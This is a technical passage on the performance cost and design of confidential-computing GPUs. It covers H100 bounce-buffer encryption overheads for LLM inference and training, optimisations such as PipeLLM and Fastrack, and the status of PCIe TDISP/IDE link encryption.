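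Even a model that fits in the GPU's memory can have this problem. A language model saves intermediate results for each conversation in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again for every token. When many people use the model at once, these caches can fill the GPU's memory, and vLLM moves some of them to the CPU's memory. In tests with this kind of swapping, confidential computing reduced OPT-30B's performance by 33–53%. At low request rates, with little or no swapping, performance was about the same with confidential computing on or off.

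*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a server that swaps whole models. One H100 handled requests for three models of 16–27 GB but could hold only one at a time. Throughput was 45–70% higher in ordinary mode, so confidential mode reduced it by 31–41%. With a 40-second deadline, the server completed 50% of requests on time in confidential mode and 70% in ordinary mode. With an 80-second deadline, it completed over 90% on time in both modes. Each answer was only 50 tokens long, so the server had little computing to do between swaps.

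The main inference results, all expressed as throughput lost relative to ordinary mode, are:

| Source | GPU and workload | Throughput lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, Llama 2 | 4–8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 NVL, Llama 3.1 8B, one request at a time | 7% |
| Yin and Wang | H200, Qwen3.6-27B, default vLLM settings | 11% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | H100, overloaded server, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15% and 17% |
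| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100, switching between three models | 31–41% |
| Tan and colleagues | H100, OPT-66B partly in CPU memory | 83–88% |

The teams used different drivers, processors and serving software, so small differences between rows mean little. The workload explains the jump to the last two rows. A company choosing hardware should first find out how often its own server would move weights or caches, because this matters more than whether the model has 7 or 14 billion parameters.

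### Training on several GPUs

Training can involve far more communication. In data-parallel training, each GPU holds a copy of the model and works on different examples. The GPUs then combine their gradients, the adjustments each calculates for the model's weights. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined how much encrypting this exchange would slow training in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*.

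The GPUs usually exchange gradients in a ring, where each one passes a piece to its neighbour. With n GPUs, the exchange takes 2(n − 1) steps. At each step, every GPU encrypts the piece it sends and decrypts the piece it receives, so each GPU performs 4(n − 1) operations. Training software splits the gradients into k groups so that it can send some while it calculates others, which raises the total per GPU to 4k(n − 1).

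On four GPUs, ResNet-50, a small image model with five groups, needs 60 operations per training step, while GPT-2 XL, with 142 groups, needs 1,704. Training steps took 8.7 times as long on average across the six models tested, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL.

These numbers come from encryption programs that the team wrote to run on the GPUs, not from a mode that H100 customers can use, because NVIDIA hadn't released a driver for encrypted multi-GPU training. The team checked the programs against a real H100 in confidential mode, but with only one GPU, so the check didn't cover traffic between GPUs. The H100's copy engines have dedicated AES hardware and might encrypt faster. GPT-2 XL was also an extreme case, because each GPU processed only one example before exchanging gradients for the whole model.

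Protected PCIe mode avoids this overhead because it leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, but training data still has to cross PCIe. In the two-GPU test of ResNet-50, encryption on the CPU took 8.6% of the running time, which had doubled. That share could overstate the overhead on a real system, because the team's CPU encryption reached only 1.82 GB/s.

Lee and colleagues recommend that systems that do encrypt gradients send them in fewer, larger groups. PyTorch's `bucket_cap_mb` setting controls the group size. Raising it to 400 MB cut the number of transfers for GPT-2 XL from 145 to 9, while each transfer took only 1.6 times as long. Training on four GPUs was still about three times slower than without encryption. Lee and colleagues also report a 7.3-fold speed-up from the change, but that would leave training nearly six times slower, so the exact benefit is unclear.

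### Launching less and encrypting in parallel

NVIDIA advises Blackwell users to give the GPU more work per kernel launch, and says that launch delays are often a bigger problem for inference than reduced bandwidth. One way to do this is with CUDA Graphs, which submit many kernels together.

Confidential.ai tested the effect with a program that imitates a language model and makes about 181 launches per token. When the program launched the kernels separately, a step took 2.64 ms in ordinary mode and 6.36 ms in confidential mode. With all the kernels in one graph, the times were 2.50 and 2.59 ms. Without a graph, confidential mode added about 20 µs per launch, well above the 12 µs the company measured for launches alone, so the formula's d isn't really constant. Real serving software can't always put a whole step into one graph.

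Adding threads to a program may not speed up bulk transfers, although encrypting on more processor cores is an obvious remedy. With all threads sharing one CUDA context on a B200, Confidential.ai measured 10.2 GB/s with one thread, the same with four, and 5.4 GB/s with sixteen.

Yin and Wang got around this by using several contexts. On an RTX Pro 6000, another Blackwell GPU, 24 contexts raised total throughput from about 5 to 35 GB/s, and extra contexts also helped on the H200. They built a model loader that spreads the weights over eight contexts. It loaded a 59 GiB model onto a B300 in 8.4 seconds, compared with 287 seconds for vLLM's default loader. An existing fast loader with no special treatment of confidential mode took 36 seconds, so slow file handling caused much of the difference.

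Setting up and removing the eight contexts took 9.4 seconds, however, so the loader creates them in advance and removes them afterwards. An H100 system with the 2024 limit of 18 contexts couldn't run 24 in any case.

### Overlapping encryption with computation

A program can also hide encryption time by encrypting data while the GPU is busy. CUDA programs normally overlap copies with GPU work by calling `cudaMemcpyAsync`, which starts a copy and returns immediately. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the call for a 32 MB copy returned after 1.43 µs in ordinary mode but took 5,252 µs in confidential mode, because the driver encrypts the data before returning. That thread can't launch more work until the call returns, so the GPU may run out of work.

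One fix is to have a separate thread wait for the copy and collect each step's results while the main thread prepares the next step. When Yin and Wang made this change to vLLM, throughput on the H200 rose by 6–7%, which recovers over half of the 11% loss. The change takes about 30 lines of code and doesn't affect the encryption.

Encrypting on a second thread helps less when the GPU is waiting for the data. If the next calculation needs a layer that the CPU hasn't encrypted yet, the second thread can't make that layer arrive sooner. The CPU would have to start encrypting before the program asks for the transfer.

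### Encrypting ahead with PipeLLM

PipeLLM does this by guessing what the program will send next. Tan and colleagues built it to work with existing serving software and an unmodified H100. It intercepts the program's CUDA copies and CUDA's calls to OpenSSL, then handles them as follows:

1. It picks out large transfers of weights and KV caches by their size. These usually exceed 128 KB, while other copies are mostly under 8 KB.
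2. It looks for a pattern. Software that keeps some layers in CPU memory sends them in the same order for every token. KV caches usually return either in the order they left or in reverse.
3. It encrypts the data it expects to need next while the GPU is still calculating, and keeps the ciphertext in private memory.
4. It blocks writes to the original data. If the program tries to change the data, the processor raises a fault and PipeLLM knows that its ciphertext is out of date.
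5. When the program requests the transfer, PipeLLM checks that it guessed correctly and copies the ciphertext into shared memory.

The difficulty is that each message needs the initialization vector (IV) that the GPU's counter will have reached when the message arrives. Suppose the next IV is 20, and PipeLLM encrypts layers 5, 6 and 7 in advance. Before requesting them, the program sends a user's prompt, which takes IV 20:

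| Layer | IV PipeLLM used | IV the GPU now expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20 | 21 |
| 6 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 | 22 | 23 |

PipeLLM predicted the layers and their order correctly, but one small copy made all three ciphertexts useless. If each layer is 2 GB, re-encrypting all three at 5.83 GB/s takes about a second, during which the GPU may be idle.

PipeLLM therefore uses higher IVs than it expects to need, which leaves room for small copies. For example, it might encrypt the layers with IVs 25, 26 and 27. After the prompt, it can send four one-byte dummy messages to move the GPU's counter from 21 to 25, then send layer 5. The dummies take about 60 µs in total, or roughly 15 µs each. PipeLLM can also reorder transfers that the program requests as a group, since the program needs all of them before it continues.

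Wrong guesses could compromise security as well as slow transfers. In the example, PipeLLM encrypted layer 5 with IV 20, and the driver then used IV 20 for the prompt under the same key. If the host obtained both ciphertexts, it could combine them to cancel the keystream. Keeping unused ciphertext in private memory prevents the host from obtaining both.

PipeLLM cut the throughput loss for models stored partly in CPU memory from as much as 88% to under 20%. For OPT-30B with KV-cache swapping, the loss fell from 33–53% to 5–14%. Prediction accounted for only part of the improvement, because PipeLLM also used several CPU threads to encrypt the model weights. But in a test of OPT-30B, PipeLLM with two threads outperformed ordinary confidential mode with four.

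Forcing PipeLLM to guess the order wrongly every time reduced performance by only 8.3%. This suggests dummy messages and spare time on the GPU can make up for most errors. However, the test used KV-cache swapping, where the GPU has other work to do. Mistakes would probably cause a larger slowdown with a model like OPT-66B, which keeps the bus busy almost constantly.

PipeLLM slightly weakens security. Its dummy messages contain no secrets, but a host that recognizes them could detect when the server is swapping and how often PipeLLM's predictions are wrong. The PipeLLM paper leaves open whether an attacker could use this information.

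Keeping the ciphertext of each layer and resending it whenever the GPU needs that layer would be faster still, because the weights don't change and the CPU would have to encrypt them only once. The H100 rejects repeated ciphertext because it looks exactly like a replay attack. Tan and colleagues suggest that future GPUs could allow safe reuse with new hardware and software support.

### Skipping the CPU's encryption with Fastrack

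Data from a customer often arrives at the CVM already encrypted. The CVM decrypts it, then encrypts it again for the GPU. Wang, Rajat and colleagues (2024), in *Fastrack*, propose removing this duplicated work. Lee and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Fastrack, describe three techniques:

- The customer and the GPU share a key. The CVM can then pass the customer's ciphertext along without encrypting it again.
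- Fastrack splits the calculation of the authentication tag. GHASH normally processes blocks one after another, which suits a GPU badly. Fastrack divides the ciphertext into chunks and authenticates them in parallel, with a number on each chunk to protect their order.
- The GPU decrypts data while it is still checking the tag.

The shared key helps most when the CPU doesn't need to read the data, as with images that a customer has already prepared for training. It seems less useful for a chatbot, because the CPU normally converts each prompt into tokens before sending it to the GPU. Prompts are also so small that encrypting them takes very little time. The shared key wouldn't help with KV caches either, because they originate on the GPU. The CVM still has to encrypt those itself or predict what the GPU will need, as PipeLLM does.

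## Why NVIDIA put the encryption in the driver

PipeLLM and Fastrack try to reduce the encryption work done by the CVM's processor. Two PCIe standards, TDISP and IDE, could remove most of that work. Hardware would encrypt the bus, and the GPU could read the CVM's private memory directly, with no bounce buffer. NVIDIA has announced support for these standards only on Blackwell and doesn't appear to have released it yet. The H100 probably lacks this support because the processors of its time couldn't have used it.

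### How TDISP and IDE work

Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects traffic on a PCIe link. Williams (2025), in *[GIT PULL] PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, a request to add the feature to Linux, describes IDE as a protocol for installing keys at each end of a link. The two ends are the GPU and the root port, where the bus meets the processor.

IDE would stop someone from tapping the bus, but the processor would still keep the GPU out of private memory. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) adds a procedure for admitting a device. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is any protected environment such as a CVM.

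Suppose the company's server and GPU supported both standards. Loading the weights would go roughly as follows:

1. A trusted part of the processor's platform, the TEE Security Manager (TSM), authenticates the GPU over SPDM, the protocol that the H100's driver also uses. It then installs IDE keys in the root port and the GPU.
2. The host assigns the GPU to the company's CVM, and the GPU locks its configuration.
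3. The TSM checks the GPU's identity and firmware measurements, then passes the evidence to the CVM.
4. The CVM makes the final decision and accepts the GPU.
5. The GPU fetches the weights from private memory by DMA. The processor decrypts them as they leave memory, the root port encrypts them for the bus, and the GPU decrypts them on arrival.

Intel's version, TDX Connect, uses the TDX module as its TSM, while AMD's version, SEV-TIO, uses firmware on a separate security processor. In both designs, according to Gu and colleagues, the IOMMU checks that a device reaches only the private memory of the CVM it belongs to.

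The TSM installs the IDE keys, though it would be simpler for an ordinary Linux driver on the host to do it. Williams explains that the CVM later relies on the TSM to verify the device, and it couldn't trust the result if the untrusted host had supplied the keys. The H100 doesn't need the TSM as an intermediary, because the driver inside the CVM agrees on keys with the GPU directly.

All the hardware along the route has to cooperate:

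- **The processor** needs a root port that supports IDE, an IOMMU that can give devices access to private memory, and a TSM.
- **The GPU** needs link encryption and a trusted component that can deal with the TSM.
- **Any PCIe switch** between them has to pass IDE traffic through, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

The host's operating system and hypervisor need new software too. Bounce buffers require far fewer changes, because a switch can forward ciphertext the same way it forwards any other data.

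### Why the H100 uses bounce buffers

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe both methods without explaining why NVIDIA chose bounce buffers for the H100. NVIDIA has stated most of the relevant facts, but their role in the decision is largely inferred.

**Processors weren't ready (stated by Intel, inferred for NVIDIA).** The TDX Connect and SEV-TIO specifications that Gu and colleagues cite both date from 2023. Intel first disclosed TDX Connect early that year, according to AnandP's *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6*, and NVIDIA opened early access to the H100's confidential mode in July. Intel's hardware support came with Xeon 6, but the Intel processor on NVIDIA's list for the February 2024 release was Emerald Rapids, from the generation before. An H100 with TDISP would therefore have had no supported Intel processor to work with.

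Intel treated the driver's encryption as temporary from the start. In July 2023, Intel described the H100 arrangement and presented TDX Connect as a faster, more robust successor. In a later white paper, Intel calls bounce buffers a "stepping stone" that provides the core functions until TDX Connect is available.

NVIDIA's engineers say they requested the confidential computing features late in the H100's hardware development. This timing probably favoured changes that fit into existing hardware units, though that is an inference. Ampere Protected Memory already encrypted data on its way out of the GPU, and adding AES hardware to the copy engines extended that idea. Building TDISP into the PCIe interface would probably have been a larger change, and the standard was new. Kardashevskiy (2025), in *[PATCH kernel v2 0/5] PCI/TSM* places TDISP in PCIe 6.0 and later, while the H100 uses PCIe 5.0.

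One reason is that AMD and Intel processors already let a CVM share pages, so NVIDIA could support both with much the same design and didn't have to wait for either company to change its chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur come close to stating this reason when they introduce the problem as giving the GPU access within the processors' existing way of handling memory.

**The hypervisor needed no special hooks.** Nertney and Mandakolathur mention this to reassure cloud providers that the GPU can't interfere with the host. It also made the H100 easier to deploy, because a provider that could already run CVMs and pass a GPU through to them didn't need a hypervisor that understood TDISP. The idea that this influenced NVIDIA's decision to put the encryption in the driver is an inference.

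One of NVIDIA's stated goals was to let applications stay largely unchanged, which explains why it put the encryption in its driver instead of asking every developer to encrypt their own data. But link encryption is also invisible to applications, so this goal doesn't explain why NVIDIA preferred the driver to the link. TDISP might even serve the goal better, because a GPU with access to private memory could support calls that fail on the H100, such as `cudaHostRegister`.

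The timing of the processors seems the most convincing reason, because it would have ruled out TDISP in 2023 regardless of what NVIDIA preferred. The other reasons help explain why bounce buffers were a practical substitute.

### Speed

Nertney and Mandakolathur say that inline encryption performs better than bounce buffers because it avoids copying data into and out of shared memory, but they give no figures. The larger saving would probably come from the CVM's processor no longer having to encrypt each transfer in software.

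If IDE ran close to the ordinary bus speed, loading 16 GB of weights would take only about a second less than on an H200 with bounce buffers. A company that keeps moving weights or key-value caches across the bus would gain far more, because it could recover most of its lost throughput without predicting transfers as PipeLLM does.

TDISP's effect on kernel launches is harder to estimate. The driver could write commands to queues in private memory much as it does on an ordinary server, which should shorten the launch delay. But some of that delay may come from other parts of NVIDIA's software, which TDISP wouldn't change.

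### One layer of protection or many

With bounce buffers, NVIDIA's software has to protect every kind of message that passes between the CVM and the GPU. Gu and colleagues argue that deciding which data needs protection complicates development and makes it more likely that some data will cross the bus unprotected. Much of the driver was written when the host was trusted, and NVIDIA has had to update each path separately.

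The exposed queue headers and memory-wipe signals found on the H100 support this. IDE would encrypt all traffic on the bus, including these signals, so a programmer couldn't forget to encrypt a message. The driver could also keep the queues in private memory.

But TDISP moves much of the complexity into firmware, the hypervisor and the host's operating system rather than removing it. The Linux request from Williams added 4,323 lines across 43 files to implement link encryption on AMD processors and only a skeleton of the TDISP operations. Most of this code runs on the host, which the CVM doesn't trust, so a bug there should stop the device from working rather than expose data. Bugs in the TSM or the GPU's firmware would be more dangerous.

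### What the company has to trust

When the driver encrypts the data, only the CVM and the GPU have the keys, so the weights stay secret even if the root port, switches and wiring between them are all faulty or hostile. With link encryption (IDE), the company has to trust the root port to encrypt its data properly.

This is a fairly small concession in practice. The root port is normally part of the processor, which already has access to everything in the CVM, and a switch that only passes IDE traffic through never gets the keys. The advantage would matter more if a flaw were found in the processor's PCIe hardware, since the H100's traffic would still be encrypted as it passed through.

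I think the access TDISP gives the GPU matters more. An H100 can reach only the CVM's shared pages, which Nertney and Mandakolathur say prevents a malicious GPU from compromising the rest of the CVM's memory. Under TDISP, the GPU could read or change any private memory the CVM had opened to it. Gu and colleagues note that Intel's design therefore requires the CVM to include the device in its trusted base.

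An attacker who found a flaw in NVIDIA's closed firmware might get the weights and prompts from an H100, because the GPU holds them in plaintext. With TDISP, the attacker might also reach the keys for the company's disk or its customers' connections, if the driver had exposed the memory pages that held them. The risk TDISP adds therefore depends on how narrowly the driver limits the GPU's access.

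### What an observer could still see

Moving the command queues into private memory would stop the host from reading or changing their headers and pointers. That would deal with the most worrying leaks on the H100, which might let an attacker skip or repeat a command.

Each packet's destination would have to stay readable to switches without the keys, so someone tapping the bus could still see when packets cross and estimate how much data they carry. As on the H100, the operator could probably tell when a public chatbot was busy.

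### How far the alternative has come

| Date | Development |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | Intel and AMD publish specifications for TDX Connect and SEV-TIO |
| 2025 | Intel announces hardware support for TDX Connect on many Xeon 6 processors |
| August 2025 | NVIDIA releases single-GPU confidential modes for Blackwell, using bounce buffers |
| November 2025 | AMD's developers post Linux patches to begin enabling SEV-TIO |
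| February 2026 | Linux 6.19 brings initial PCIe link encryption |
| August 2026 | NVIDIA's driver 595.91.07 still includes fixes for bounce-buffer modes |

The hardware arrived well before the software. When AnandP, an Intel employee, announced the Xeon 6 support, they expected the host software and devices to be ready later in 2025 at the earliest. Microsoft had committed to TDX Connect for future Azure machines, but said that work was in early development.

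NVIDIA's August 2025 documents could easily mislead a buyer. In the white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur present TDISP and IDE as an alternative for Blackwell customers with a compatible processor, firmware and driver, but later say that inline encryption will be possible "in the future". NVIDIA's release notes from that month describe every mode supported in that release, including both Blackwell modes, as using a bounce buffer. Gu and colleagues report that this was still true of Hopper and Blackwell with driver 590.

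Williams's request for Linux 6.19 included AMD's implementation of link encryption, with those for other processors to follow in later versions. The full TDISP procedure for admitting a device to a CVM was left for future work. Kardashevskiy's plan for the AMD patches also starts with encryption that involves only the host, then moves on to TDISP. The first stage can protect ordinary PCIe traffic from someone tapping the bus, but it doesn't let a GPU access private memory.

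More recent drivers show little sign of a switch. NVIDIA's *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* (2026), the release notes for a driver dated 3 August, describes a fix for a CUDA timing function that was unreliable in "bounce-buffer CC modes". The driver now waits for valid timestamps before reading them. The wording may mean that NVIDIA is preparing other modes, but the notes don't mention TDISP or IDE. They also don't show whether another driver or a private preview supports them.

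Cloud providers have built services on the older method. Google Cloud uses the driver's encrypted bounce buffer for its confidential H100 machines. Ferron-Jones and Middleton, in *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration*, list Alibaba, ByteDance, Google and Oracle as running bounce-buffer systems in production. Ferron-Jones works at Intel and Middleton at NVIDIA, so both have products to promote, but they acknowledge that TDX Connect still depends on the software maturing. Their reference design uses bounce buffers for the H100, H200, B200 and B300.

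A company choosing new hardware could reasonably buy a Blackwell GPU and a processor with TDX Connect or SEV-TIO, hoping to use TDISP later. It should plan capacity around bounce buffers until NVIDIA names a driver that supports TDISP. For existing H100s, bounce buffers will probably remain the only option.
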